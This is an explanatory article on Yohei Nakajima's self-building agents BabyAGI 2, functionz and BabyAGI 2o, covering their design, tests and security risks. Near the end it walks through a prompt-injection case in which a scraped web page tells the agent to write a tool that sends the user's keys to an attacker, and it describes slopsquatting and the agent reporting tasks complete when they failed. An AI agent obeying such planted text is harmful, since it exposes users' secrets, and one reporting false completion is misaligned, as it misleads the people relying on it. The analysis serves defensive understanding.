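# BabyAGI 2, functionz and BabyAGI 2o: Yohei Nakajima's self-building agents

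## Why Nakajima wanted an agent that builds itself

BabyAGI 2 and BabyAGI 2o are open-source Python programs that the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released in the autumn of 2024. Both explore the idea that an AI agent could write the code it needs, without a programmer having to add each ability. They are named after BabyAGI, a much smaller program that Nakajima published in the spring of 2023 and that helped set off a wave of interest in AI agents.

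A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text and code. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a program that calls an LLM repeatedly and acts on its replies to complete a task. It acts through tools, which are functions such as a web search or a database query. The program gives the LLM each tool's name, purpose and parameters, the LLM replies with a tool's name and the values to pass to it, and the program runs the tool. In most agents, a human developer writes the tools. A self-building agent writes new functions or tools itself and registers them, which means adding them to the set it can call. This extends the program around the LLM but does not change the LLM's weights, the numbers set by training.

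When the hosts of the podcast Zero Knowledge asked Nakajima in mid-2023 what an agent was, he said he used the word to mean software that uses AI to accomplish more complex tasks, but declined to define it for anyone else. He also drew a distinction that runs through his later work. He writes every prompt and fixes the order of the steps in a "handcrafted" agent, while an autonomous agent receives an objective and has to work out the steps.

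### From BabyAGI to BabyAGI 2o

Nakajima studied economics and finance, worked at the startup accelerator Techstars and at Scrum Ventures, and co-founded the investment firm Untapped Capital in 2020, according to the biography in AI Engineer's *Yohei Nakajima*. He codes at night, and in Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself*, an October 2024 interview, he calls it an "incredibly fun hobby" and compares it to the blog posts other investors write about what they learn. By his count, BabyAGI was his seventieth AI project. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a late 2023 podcast interview, he said he still did not know how to use Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. He would start a program in ChatGPT on his phone, paste it into the coding site Replit to get it running, and then paste the result into GitHub, where developers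 share code.

BabyAGI began as a weekend challenge to prototype an "autonomous startup founder". People were asking ChatGPT to be their co-founder and then doing whatever it told them, and Nakajima wondered whether he could remove the person from the process. He wrote a program that loops through three prompts, starting from an objective and a first task supplied by the user. The first prompt has the LLM execute the task at the top of the list, the second shows it the result and asks for any new tasks, and the third has it prioritize the list. The loop runs until somebody stops it. The program also stored earlier tasks in a database that could be searched by meaning, so that related tasks could inform the new ones. It was 105 lines of code, according to Nakajima's original *BabyAGI* README.

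"Execute" overstates what the original version did, because it did not act on its own answers. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that when asked to build a company, it wrote about building one. *BabyAGI*, the documentation for a version by another developer group, LangChain, likewise says that running the loop without tools yields a list of tasks but no concrete results. The name came from a friend's joking comment online, and Nakajima wrote in the README that he did not mean to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

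He shared the agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023 and opened the GitHub repository on 3 April. The publication Every calls BabyAGI the first open-source autonomous agent, but Nakajima told The Cognitive Revolution that it was only the first popular one. Other developers soon sent in improvements, but he disliked reading their code, so he went back to his original file and modified that. He gave the variants names like BabyBeeAGI, BabyCatAGI and BabyDeerAGI because he could not remember version numbers.

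Every reports that he had released seven of these variants by October 2024. By then he had also changed direction. Nakajima moved the 2023 program to an archive repository, which he labelled a September 2024 snapshot, and replaced it with BabyAGI 2, whose core, functionz, stores functions in a database. The launch dates come from post IDs on X, which encode the time of posting. The thread introducing BabyAGI 2 dates from 30 September 2024, and the thread with examples of BabyAGI 2o, which writes its tools during a task, dates from 17 October. Every's *Transcript of 'Building AI That Builds Itself'* (2024) followed on 23 October.

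### "The simplest thing that can build itself"

Nakajima gives the reason for the new design in one sentence of his README for BabyAGI 2 (2024). Earlier efforts to expand BabyAGI, he writes, had made it clear that the optimal route to a general autonomous agent is "to build the simplest thing that can build itself". He does not list those efforts or explain what went wrong with them. The interviews supply some of the missing steps, and the rest is inference. Laid out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

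1. *A general agent needs more abilities than a developer can add by hand.* This is inferred. Nakajima comes closest to it in the Zero Knowledge interview, where he compares his work to building a Rube Goldberg machine: he sets the marble rolling, watches it fall off partway down, adjusts the machine and starts again from the beginning.
2. *LLMs can now write the code for new abilities.* Nakajima says this, though at first about himself. In 2023 he thought that he and ChatGPT together had the skill set of a developer. He applied it to agents in a 2026 conference talk, asking why, if agents are so awesome, he was still the one building them.
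3. *So the developer should supply a small core and let it write the rest.* This is the README's explicit claim.
4. *As functions accumulate, the agent becomes more general.* Nakajima does describe agents that reuse existing functions to write new ones. That this adds up to generality is inferred, but without it the word "general" has no support.

The README gives no separate reason for "simplest". Simplicity seems to appeal to Nakajima partly for practical reasons. He credits it for BabyAGI's popularity, and he told Zero Knowledge that he was experimenting with the core framework instead of adding tools because it is easier to rip everything apart when nothing else is connected to it. He also needed to paste whole scripts into ChatGPT, which is much easier when they are short. These are good reasons for a hobbyist to keep a program small, but weaker reasons to think that a small program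 is the best starting point for a general agent.

Nakajima's belief in accumulation plausibly comes from his own habits. Long before BabyAGI, he wrote small scripts to avoid data entry, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that these "stack on top of each other". Once he had written code to scrape a thousand websites, for example, he could find it and adapt it for the next job. He guessed that his tool for researching investments had been built up over about 15 projects. A self-building agent would write and reuse its own code in the same way.

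### Does a simple core suffice?

The 2023 BabyAGI was about as simple as an agent gets, and it failed. "It didn't work at all," Nakajima (2026) said to laughter in his talk *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)*. The failure did not put him off simple cores, and in the same talk he called "the simplest thing that can build itself" his research theme of the past three years, across nine iterations of BabyAGI. On the argument above, the first version lacked any way to turn the LLM's text into a new ability.

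Even with a simple core, a self-building agent has to work out which function is missing, write it, interpret the error when it breaks and judge whether the task is done. The LLM does nearly all of this, so "simplest" describes only the part that Nakajima wrote. His claim seems to assume a capable LLM, since a small core achieves little with a weak one. If the LLM is strong enough, perhaps almost any core would do.

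Nakajima addressed a version of this objection near the end of the 2026 talk. He said some people expect the program around the model (the "harness") to disappear as models improve, but he was "starting to think that's not true". In his view, a long-running agent needs a record of its own experience as well as the general expectations a model gets from training. The written version of the talk adds that better reasoning does not by itself supply the history of one agent's decisions, failures and revisions. He called this a hypothesis and cautioned that he does not know how to train models.

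The reply is reasonable, but it gives a reason for the core to have a memory without explaining why the core should be simple. ActiveGraph, the system he was presenting, is harder to understand than 105 lines of code that a newcomer could read in one short sitting. It rests on the permanent event log that he describes in his paper *The Log is the Agent* (2026), and he admitted that ActiveGraph is "pretty unintuitive" to program. He said he would never write code for it himself, though AI seems to be good at it.

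### Do more functions make an agent more general?

If an LLM can write a working function for a task whenever the task comes up, storing the function saves time and money and preserves a version that worked, but does not by itself let the agent do anything new. A stored function extends what the agent can do only if it contains something the LLM could not easily produce again, such as a fix that took many failed attempts, or if other functions can build on it to do jobs whose code would be too long to write in one go.

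Access to outside data also made Nakajima's general agent more useful. By late 2023, once it was connected to the web, the company database Crunchbase and his own file of contacts, he was using it "all the time", mostly for research. Before a call with a large company, he would have BabyAGI find its business units and propose three uses of LLMs for each. If the company had seven units, a ten-second prompt gave him 21 ideas, which he could review in thirty seconds. But the agent had not built those connections itself, and for web research Nakajima often used another developer's version because his own "aren't that stable".

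A growing collection of functions also needs upkeep. The agent has to pick the right function out of many, and a faulty one can cause errors in everything that later depends on it. In 2023, Nakajima estimated that he actively used 20 to 30 percent of his own projects and had, to some extent, retired the rest. An agent that keeps everything it writes would need some way to decide which functions to retire, as he did with his projects.

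Nakajima does not seem to have answered this worry directly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that fully general agents would take longer to build than specialised ones, that most startups with revenue were starting with one type of customer and one problem, and that he expected their products to generalise over time. In the Every interview, he similarly advises founders to solve the customer's immediate problem, but with modular pieces they can reuse later. Both times, he treats generality as something built up piece by piece. He may be right, but he offers no test of this expectation.

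### Tools as extensions of their maker

Nakajima also told Every that he thinks of the tools he builds as extensions of himself, so working on them feels like working on himself. He gave the example of someone who has used a hammer for a lifetime and whose brain treats it almost as an extension of the body. So when a tool runs into an error, he examines how he would solve the problem, tries to abstract "the highest level pattern" and feeds that back to the AI. A year earlier, he had described much the same routine as closing the gap between what BabyAGI did and what he would have done. The original loop also follows his working day, in which he starts at the top of his task list, adds tasks as he finishes others, and reorders the list every so often.

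This is in slight tension with the idea of an agent that builds itself. If the improvements came from Nakajima watching his own thinking, an agent that works without him needs another source of correction, such as error messages or test results. He does not discuss the tension in these terms.

### What he claimed for BabyAGI 2, and what he has said about safety

Near the top of the BabyAGI 2 README, Nakajima cautions that he "has never held a job as a developer" and that the code is not for production use. He says he is sharing it to spread ideas, spark discussion and give experienced developers something to play with. Further down, he warns that the self-building features are drafts that "may not function as intended" and need significant improvement, and that the code they generate is minimal. He was working on the project alone, on nights and weekends. The *BabyAGI* page on PyPI, the Python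 package index, repeats the draft warning but omits the notice about his background.

The promotional text for AI Tinkerers' *Can AI Design Its Own Tools?* (2025), an interview with Nakajima about BabyAGI 2, goes further than anything in his README. It advertises "self-evolving intelligence" that becomes more sophisticated with every task. Nakajima's account of the drafts is a better guide to what a user should expect.

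Nakajima appears to have made no general statement about the safety of agents that write their own code. He has made scattered remarks on safety, most of them before BabyAGI 2. In 2023 he gave the original BabyAGI the objective of making as many paperclips as possible, after the thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys everything else. The program's first step was to draw up safety protocols. This is weak evidence, since the program could only produce text and, as Nakajima partly acknowledged to Zero Knowledge, people had already discussed the paperclip story widely. He argued in that interview that building such systems in public was safer than building them in private with no oversight, and that those of the day could not destroy humanity. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a broad slowdown of AI would be wrong, though particular dangerous types of AI were worth discussing,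 and that the pessimists' voice was as important as his own optimism.

Those remarks concern AI in general, or an agent that could not yet do much. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had a more specific worry. He told Kahn in an April 2023 interview that agents built on LLMs could be much more powerful than the LLMs alone, and that it was easy to imagine them becoming difficult to control. That worry is greater for an agent that can add to its own abilities. Nakajima's READMEs offer practical safety advice, including a warning to run BabyAGI 2o in a safe environment. In the 2026 talk he went somewhat further and described rules for which changes an agent may make to itself. Adding a source article might need no permission, but for a change to one of the agent's own prompts, he said, "maybe you want human in the loop".

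## Storing functions and writing new ones in BabyAGI 2

The core of BabyAGI 2 is functionz, a library for storing and running Python functions. Most of BabyAGI 2 is not autonomous, and a programmer could use functionz without calling an LLM. The self-building part consists of two draft functions, `process_user_input` and `self_build`, which use functionz to look up existing code and save new code.

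### Registering and running a function

In an ordinary Python program, a developer writes a function in a file so that other code can call it. With functionz, the developer adds a line above the function, `@babyagi.register_function()`, and functionz saves the function in a database. According to Nakajima's README, that line can also declare what the function needs and what it is for:

- `imports` lists outside libraries, such as Python's `math`.
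- `dependencies` lists other stored functions that this one calls.
- `key_dependencies` lists secret keys, such as the one that gives a program access to OpenAI's models.
- `description`, inside a field called `metadata`, explains in plain language what the function does.

Nakajima's main example calculates the volume of a cylinder. It calls another function, `circle_area`, and multiplies the result by the height. The README never defines `circle_area`, so anyone trying the example has to register it first. A minimal version of the pair might look like this:

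```python
import babyagi

@babyagi.register_function(
    imports=["math"],
    metadata={"description": "Area of a circle, from its radius."}
)
def circle_area(radius):
    import math
    return math.pi * radius ** 2

@babyagi.register_function(
    dependencies=["circle_area"],
    metadata={"description": "Volume of a cylinder."}
)
def cylinder_volume(radius, height):
    return circle_area(radius) * height
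```

Suppose the user calls `babyagi.cylinder_volume(2, 5)`. functionz finds `cylinder_volume` in the database, looks up its dependency, `circle_area`, and loads it and the `math` library before running the code. The area is π × 2², or about 12.57, and multiplying by 5 gives a volume of about 62.8.

functionz logs every call, with its inputs, output, running time and any errors. It also logs how the functions relate to each other. Going by that description, this one call should leave a trace roughly like the following:

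1. `cylinder_volume` starts, with radius 2 and height 5.
2. `circle_area` starts, with radius 2.
3. `circle_area` finishes and returns 12.57.
4. `cylinder_volume` finishes and returns 62.83.

Nakajima's own version of `cylinder_volume` declares the `math` library and an OpenAI key but uses neither. This is harmless, since he wanted to show all the fields in one example. But he describes no check that a function's declarations match its code, and that matters more once an LLM writes them. If the LLM leaves out a dependency, the function will probably fail when it runs. If it lists a key that the function doesn't need, it may give the code unnecessary access to a secret.

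### What the database adds

A plain Python file would calculate the same volume more simply, but the database becomes useful when a program, rather than a person, adds the functions. An agent can save a function while running and find it again after a restart, whereas BabyAGI 2o keeps its tools only in memory. *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, likewise describes an agent that loads, runs and updates stored functions as it builds itself.

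The database also stores dependencies as a graph that links each function to whatever it needs. Before changing `circle_area`, a user can look up which functions rely on it. With an ordinary file, they would have to search the code to find out.

functionz also includes functions for updating code and retrieving stored versions, so if an update breaks `circle_area`, the earlier code should still be available to compare or restore. Git does this for files and has many more features, but the advantage of functionz is that an agent can access versions the same way it accesses everything else, by calling a function. Nakajima does not describe a procedure for restoring an old version or say whether an agent would do so on its own.

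In his examples, a function names its dependencies without specifying a version. This suggests that `cylinder_volume` will use the current version of `circle_area`, so a correction or a new mistake in `circle_area` would reach every function that depends on it.

### Function packs and the dashboard

A function pack is a file of related functions that functionz can load together. Users can write their own packs, and functionz automatically loads two, the default pack and the AI pack. The default pack contains the functions for running, adding and updating other functions, and for managing keys, setting triggers and reading logs. The AI pack uses an LLM to write function descriptions and can search for functions similar to a request.

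The default pack makes self-building fairly easy to set up. It includes a function for adding functions, so an agent that can call functions can also add them. But the pack also includes a function that retrieves secret keys. Nakajima describes no restriction on what can call it, and unless functionz has one, code that an LLM has just written could presumably fetch any key the user has stored.

BabyAGI 2 has a dashboard, a web page where people can edit functions, view their dependencies, set triggers, read the log and enter keys. The sample code in the README starts it with the host set to `0.0.0.0`, which makes the page accept connections from other machines on the network. The instructions then tell the user to open it at `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself, so a beginner could easily miss that other machines can connect too. Nakajima may have chosen `0.0.0.0` because hosted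 coding sites such as Replit, where he does much of his work, generally need it to display a web app.

Nakajima describes no login for the dashboard. If it has none, anyone who can reach port 8080 could probably read the logs and use the stored keys. They could probably also register and run their own functions, which amounts to taking control of the program. A home router usually blocks connections from outside, but a rented server with that port open would be exposed to the internet. Changing the host to `127.0.0.1` limits the dashboard to the user's machine.

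The log could be a second way for keys to leak. Nakajima writes that users can add keys "securely" through the dashboard, but he doesn't explain what protects them. He also writes that functionz records the inputs of every function call. Taken literally, that includes the call that adds a key, so the log would contain the key itself. functionz may well make an exception for that call, but a user should check before sharing a log.

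### Triggers, and how they can run forever

A trigger runs one function automatically after another function or event. Nakajima's example is a trigger that generates a description whenever someone adds or updates a function. If a user registers `circle_area` without a description, the trigger has the LLM read the code and write one, and functionz saves it. The AI pack can also create an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A search for "size of a round surface" could then find `circle_area`, even though the two share no words.

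The same trigger can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose functionz treats saving a description as an update to the function. The trigger responds to updates, so it gets another description from the LLM, saves it, and sets itself off again. Each round costs money, and nothing in the rule ends the loop. Two triggers can also form a loop if each updates something that sets off the other.

A process can also continue indefinitely without going in a circle. For example, a trigger might have the LLM write a test for each new function. If functionz stores that test as a new function, the LLM then writes a test for the test, and so on, filling the database.

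Nakajima warns users to manage triggers carefully to avoid "unintended recursive executions". He describes no built-in limit, so users apparently have to prevent the problem themselves, for instance by letting the trigger run only when a function has no description yet. His later system, ActiveGraph, consists almost entirely of functions that react to each other's changes, and in *The Log is the Agent* he acknowledges that it can loop too. He therefore limits the number of events and LLM calls in each run, as well as its recursion depth, duration and cost. This budget, which he calls "a blunt instrument", stops a runaway process only after it has reached a limit.

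### From a request to new functions

`process_user_input` takes a request in ordinary language and writes functions to handle it if necessary. In Nakajima's example, the request is to get today's score from the sports site ESPN and email it to a test address. The README describes the steps only briefly, so the right-hand column below is a guess at what they would produce for this request.

| Step | Documented | Likely result for the sports score |
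|---|---|---|
| Look for a match | Decide whether to use an existing function or write new ones | A new database has nothing for scores or email, so write new ones |
| Split the job | Break it down into smaller, reusable parts | Download a web page, find the score on it, send an email |
| Write the parts | Generate the functions, which then appear in the dashboard | Three functions, with their imports, dependencies and keys |
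| Combine them | Join the parts in a final function | A fourth function that calls the other three in order |

Splitting the job is meant to let later requests reuse the parts. If the user next asks for a weather forecast by email, the agent should only need to write the weather part, provided the LLM wrote an email function that accepts any address and any message. If it wrote the test address into the code, the function is of little use for anything else. Reuse therefore depends heavily on how generally the LLM writes each part, and the README's only guidance on this is the word "reusable".

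The request also leaves out things the agent would need. "Today's score" doesn't specify a sport or a game. The sample code supplies only an OpenAI key, but sending an email normally requires an account with a mail service, so the LLM could write a reasonable email function that can't send anything until the user adds another key. Nakajima tells users to expect new functions in the dashboard, but he doesn't say that the email will arrive or that the program runs the final function.

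Nakajima doesn't explain how `process_user_input` decides that an existing function matches, and he gives no threshold for how similar a function has to be. The AI pack has functions that find or choose similar functions based on a prompt, and it creates the embeddings that such a search would need. A natural design would use embeddings to make a shortlist and then have the LLM pick from it, but that is an inference.

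A similar description also doesn't guarantee that a function will do what the agent needs. A function that gets yesterday's score has almost the same description as one that gets today's, but it would return the wrong answer without raising an error. If the search is too loose, the agent uses functions that don't quite fit, and if it is too strict, the agent keeps writing new versions of functions it already has.

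Nakajima doesn't describe any test that BabyAGI 2 runs on new code before storing it. AI Tinkerers advertised its 2025 interview with him as showing AI that can "create, test, and optimize its own tools", but his documentation supports only the claim that it can create them. His warnings about the drafts suggest that he left the checking to the user. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists no changes to the repository between 6 November 2024 and May 2025, so the drafts seem to have stayed drafts at least until then. In his later work, Nakajima added checks that a proposed change must pass before the agent adopts it.

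Without a test, the first real use of a function serves as one, and the log will at least show whether the code crashed. Some functions would be harder to test beforehand than others. For example, running the email function to see if it works sends a real email. *The Log is the Agent* acknowledges a related limit in ActiveGraph: a tool that changes something in the outside world does so the first time it runs, however good the records are. A programmer would usually test the email function with a stand-in for the mail service, which a self-building agent would also have to write.

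### Duplicates and faulty parts

An agent that has stored a function named `send_email` may later be asked to notify the sales team about a new customer. If its search misses the stored function, the LLM may write `notify_team`, which also sends an email. After a few months, there could be five functions that do nearly the same thing. Each duplicate makes the next search harder, because the agent has to choose among nearly identical descriptions, and fixing one function leaves the other four unchanged. Stored versions don't help, since they presumably track changes to one function, not copies under other names. A person can delete duplicates in the dashboard after checking what depends on them. Nakajima describes no automatic clean-up.

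Faulty parts are probably the more serious problem. If the LLM had written `circle_area` with the formula for a circle's circumference, 2πr, instead of πr², the cylinder from the earlier example would still have a volume of 62.8, because both formulas give 12.57 for a radius of 2. Anyone who checked only that case would conclude that the function worked. But for a radius of 3 and a height of 5, the faulty version would give about 94.2 instead of 141.4. The log would show a normal call, because Python would run the code without an error.

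The agent may have used `circle_area` in functions for the capacity of a tank or the flow through a pipe before somebody notices the error. functionz makes the repair easier once somebody suspects `circle_area`, but neither its dependency graph nor its log gives them a reason to suspect it. The graph shows which functions use `circle_area`, correcting it should fix them all, and the log shows which earlier results to recalculate.

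### Inventing tasks with self_build

With `self_build`, the user doesn't have to write a request. The user describes a person and gives a number, and the LLM generates that many different tasks the person might ask an AI assistant to do. Each task then goes to `process_user_input`, which writes new functions if the existing ones aren't enough. Nakajima's example asks for three tasks for a salesperson at a company that sells business software by subscription. He doesn't list the resulting tasks, but they might include drafting a follow-up email, summarizing news about a potential customer and finding deals with no recent activity. If each task needed three parts and a final function, one line of code could add as many as 12 functions to the database.

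Foundation Capital's *The paradox of self-building agents* summarizes a talk in which Nakajima ranked agents by how independently they build. A level 0 agent has a fixed set of tools. A level 1 agent builds a tool on request, which the article compares to an intern asking permission, and a level 2 agent builds a tool when it needs one, like a junior employee making routine decisions. The article connects these levels with BabyAGI 2o, but `process_user_input` seems to fit level 2 because the user asks only for a score and the program determines that this requires an email function. `self_build` goes further, since the LLM also generates the need.

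The agent could prepare functions overnight so that the salesperson doesn't have to wait for the LLM to write code during the working day. Tasks for the same person are also likely to share parts, so if the first task produces a good email function, later tasks can use it.

But the salesperson may never ask for any of the three. Even Nakajima actively used only a minority of his own projects, many of which he had built for jobs he needed to do. An LLM working from a one-line job description seems likely to do worse. It doesn't know which customer database the company uses, for example, so it would have to guess or write something generic. Unused functions cost money to generate and stay in BabyAGI 2's database, where they turn up in later searches.

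Mistakes in invented tasks are also harder to catch because nobody is waiting for the results, whereas someone who asks for a sports score will notice if the email never comes. A faulty function could remain unnoticed in the database until the agent builds something else on top of it. The log might be a better source of tasks because it contains the user's real requests.

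## How BabyAGI 2o makes its own tools while it works

BabyAGI 2o writes its tools during a task and does not use the database. In *babyagi 2o*, Nakajima (2024) presents it as an attempt at "the simplest self-building autonomous agent". The whole agent is one 174-line Python file.

The agent starts with three tools:

- `create_or_update_tool` takes a name, some Python code, a description and a set of parameters, and makes a tool out of them.
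- `install_package` downloads a Python library with pip, Python's standard installer.
- `task_completed` takes no parameters and signals that the task is done.

The agent has to write everything else. It can't search the web or open a file, for example, until it has made a tool for that.

### One pass of the loop

The user types in a task once, at the start. The program places it after a system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the LLM with every request. Nakajima's prompt describes the three tools, lists the names of the secret keys on the machine, and tells the LLM to keep building and using tools until the task is finished. Each pass then goes like this:

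1. The program sends the LLM the whole conversation so far and the current list of tools.
2. The LLM replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The program adds the reply to the conversation.
3. The program runs the tool calls in order and adds each result to the conversation. If a tool fails, the error message takes the place of the result.
4. If one of the calls was to `task_completed`, the loop ends. Otherwise the program waits two seconds and starts the next pass.

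The requests go through LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single way to contact LLMs from many companies, so the user can choose any LLM that supports tool calls.

The loop stops after 50 passes, which caps the number of requests to the LLM but not the time or money a run can take. Tools have no time limit, so one stuck in an endless loop would hang the program.

The program also keeps only the beginning of any tool result longer than 5,000 characters and adds a note giving the original length. Otherwise, one long web page could take up most of the conversation, which the program resends on every pass. But a news site's source code usually begins with scripts and layout, so a tool that returns the raw page may well lose the headlines. The LLM therefore has to write a scraper that extracts them.

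### How text becomes a tool

Suppose the LLM calls `create_or_update_tool` with the name `scrape_techmeme` and the code for a function of that name. At this point the code is only text. Two lines of the program turn it into a tool:

```python
exec(code, globals())
register_tool(name, globals()[name], description, parameters)
```

`exec` is Python's command for running text as code. Running a function's definition creates the function and stores it under its name, but doesn't run it. The second line looks up `scrape_techmeme` and registers it. The program can now run the function, and the list that the LLM receives on the next pass includes the function's name, description and parameters.

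However, `exec` runs all of the text, not just the function definition. If the LLM adds a line outside the function, such as a test call or a command that deletes a file, that line runs immediately.

Looking up the function by name can also go wrong. If the LLM names a tool `scrape_techmeme` but its code defines `get_headlines`, the lookup fails and the program returns an error, which the LLM can fix. But if an earlier `scrape_techmeme` already exists, the program registers that old code under the new description and reports success.

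A new tool replaces any existing tool of the same name, so the LLM can repair a tool by sending corrected code under the old name. The three starting tools can be replaced in the same way. The LLM could improve `install_package` by making its errors more helpful, but it could also break `create_or_update_tool` and then have no obvious way to repair it.

The LLM can also change parts of the program that aren't tools, because the code it writes shares a namespace with the program. The main loop calls the LLM through a function named `completion`. If a new tool's code defines a helper function with the same name, the next pass calls the helper instead, and the agent can no longer reach the LLM. Nakajima probably didn't intend this kind of self-modification.

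### An example: summarizing the headlines

One example in the README is to scrape Techmeme, a site that collects technology news, and summarize its headlines. The trace below is illustrative and does not come from a real run. It assumes the LLM's scraper uses Beautiful Soup, a library for extracting text from web pages, and that the user hasn't installed it.

| Pass | The LLM's reply | The program's response |
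|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `create_or_update_tool` with code for `scrape_techmeme` | Registers the tool |
| 2 | Calls `scrape_techmeme` | Returns an error: no module named `bs4` |
| 3 | Calls `install_package` with the name `beautifulsoup4` | Installs the library |
| 4 | Calls `scrape_techmeme` again | Returns a list of headlines |
| 5 | Writes the summary and calls `task_completed` | Prints the summary and stops |

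Pass 1 succeeds because the LLM put the import inside the function, and Python doesn't look for the library until the function runs. If the import had been at the top of the code, pass 1 would have failed, and the LLM would have had to install the library and send the code again.

In pass 3, the LLM has to know that the library Python code calls `bs4` is in a package named `beautifulsoup4`, because the error message doesn't include the package name. The LLM writes the summary itself, so it only needs a tool to fetch the headlines.

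### What the program doesn't check

The LLM alone decides when a task is done, because `task_completed` checks nothing and only returns a fixed sentence. The LLM can also ask to create a new tool, use it and call `task_completed` in one reply. The program would run all three and stop without showing the LLM whether the first two had worked.

The program doesn't test new tools either. It reports that a tool was created successfully if Python could run the definition, so a scraper that returns an empty list would pass. When something fails, the LLM gets less information than a person watching the screen. For example, if an installation fails, pip prints an explanation on the screen, but the LLM receives only the fact that the command failed.

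Even a fairly simple check before each tool call might help. *StateMirror* (2026) analyzed 4,398 runs of coding agents and introduced a detector that compares each tool call with the state of the agent's environment before the call runs. Feedback from the detector corrected 95% of the invalid calls and reduced task time by 15.8%. Such a detector would catch calls based on false assumptions about the environment, but probably not a tool that runs normally and returns the wrong answer.

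The system prompt lets the LLM ask the user for input if absolutely necessary, but the loop displays the question and starts the next pass without waiting for a reply. To get one, the LLM would have to write a tool that uses Python's `input` function.

A malformed tool call can make the rest of a run fail. The LLM sends a tool's parameters as JSON, a text format with strict rules that it sometimes breaks. The program adds the LLM's reply to the conversation on line 150 but doesn't read the parameters until line 154. If it can't read them, it prints an error and goes on to the next pass, leaving the tool call in the conversation without a result. Services such as OpenAI's generally require a result for every call, and one that enforces this would reject the conversation on every later pass because nothing removes the faulty call.

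In a log from October 2024, the agent recovered from a formatting error. The log comes from *【babyagi-2o】自分でエラー修正できるAIエージェント!GPT-4oと比較してみた*, a hands-on test in which the Japanese AI consultancy WEEL asked the agent for a function to display the current time. On the first pass, GPT-4 put raw line breaks in the JSON, which the format forbids. This time LiteLLM rejected the reply before the program reached line 150, so the conversation stayed intact. The program sent the same request again, GPT-4 got the format right, and the agent finished on the fifth pass.

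WEEL presents the program as an agent that fixes its own errors, but in this case the LLM never saw the error and the program just tried again. The retry happened to produce a better function. The first version would have printed the time on the screen without returning it, so the LLM would have received an empty result.

### What remains after a run

When the program ends, the tools vanish. Any packages it installed and any files it saved stay on the machine.

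The README's introduction states that the functions are not stored, but its feature list mentions functions "reused in future tasks". In normal use, the program accepts one task and then exits, so no later task can reuse them. The functions would carry over between tasks if a programmer loaded the file into a longer Python session and called the main loop several times. Nakajima may have had this in mind, but he doesn't explain how to do it.

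He said he wanted to integrate 2o with BabyAGI 2 so that the functionz database would store the tools, but there is no sign that he did. Persistent tools seem to have come in a separate program instead. Ravi's *babyagi3*, a page by a company that sells email addresses and phone numbers for AI agents, describes a later Nakajima agent that writes tools during a session and keeps them after a restart.

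Nakajima later gave another reason to keep records in *The Log is the Agent*, which argues that self-modification is dangerous in conventional agents because it is "invisible and irreversible". BabyAGI 2o partly fits this description. It prints each new tool's code on the screen and keeps old versions in the conversation during the run, but it saves neither and has no command for restoring an earlier version.

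### How well it works

Nakajima introduces his examples as fun ones that "sometimes" work, but he gives no success rate for any of them. Besides the Techmeme summary, they include describing an image in the user's folder and making a Halloween flyer. For the flyer, the agent has to generate a background with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, add a message in big letters and save the result.

WEEL tried the Techmeme and flyer tasks, planning to compare the results with GPT-4o's. For Techmeme, BabyAGI 2o listed about ten stories under six headings, and GPT-4o listed four. The tester searched Techmeme's home page for both lists, found neither, and concluded that there was no way to tell where the text had come from.

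This is weak evidence against either system. A summary rewords the headlines, so searching for its wording could easily find nothing, and a news site's home page changes during the day. Both lists also included a court's temporary stay in Google's dispute with Epic Games and a clause about AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. This overlap suggests that both systems found real news, though not necessarily on Techmeme.

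BabyAGI 2o did worse on the flyer. Over several attempts, it alternated between reporting completion and stopping with an error. Even when it reported completion, the image was either missing or too damaged to open. A program can easily fail this way if it accepts the LLM's report that a task is done without checking. WEEL reported no GPT-4o result for the flyer and judged BabyAGI 2o not yet practical.

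One tester made only a handful of runs and did not score them. WEEL's instructions set BabyAGI 2o to use GPT-4, and the log of the clock task shows a version from June 2023, so the test probably compared an older LLM running in Nakajima's program with a newer one running without it. A poor result could be due to either the program or the LLM. A current LLM would probably write better scrapers and make fewer malformed calls, but the program would still rely on the LLM alone to decide whether a task was finished.

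### The risks of running the LLM's code

Near the top of the README, Nakajima asks people to use "a safe environment" and to be mindful of what they request, because the program installs packages and runs code based on an LLM's output. He tests it on Replit rather than on his own computer. The repository also includes settings for a container, which gives the program a file system separate from the user's.

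The caution is warranted because the code the LLM writes runs inside the main program and can do whatever the program can. On an ordinary computer, that includes deleting the user's files and sending data to any server.

It also includes reading secret keys. Users normally supply keys through environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. BabyAGI 2o looks for variables with words like `API_KEY` or `TOKEN` in their names and lists those names, but not the keys themselves, in the system prompt. The list doesn't limit what the code can read. `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, the usual name for a secret key to Amazon's cloud services, doesn't match any of the patterns, but a tool could still read it. The agent does need access to some keys, such as the DALL-E key for making the flyer.

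An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page telling the LLM to write a tool that sends the keys to the attacker. When the agent scrapes the page, its text enters the conversation. The LLM might ignore the instructions, but nothing in the program would stop it from obeying them. Running the agent in a container wouldn't prevent this either, because the agent needs the keys and a network connection to work. A disposable environment that holds a single key with a low spending limit would be safer.

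### The risks of installing what the LLM names

`install_package` installs whatever package the LLM names, without asking the user. If the LLM invents a name, pip usually finds nothing, and the LLM can try another. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, and an attacker might choose one that LLMs tend to invent, which is called slopsquatting. pip would then install the attacker's package, and the program would report success.

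LLMs still invent package names fairly often. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five LLMs released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the Python answers, between 4.4% and 6.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five invented the same 104 names across Python and JavaScript, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several LLMs.

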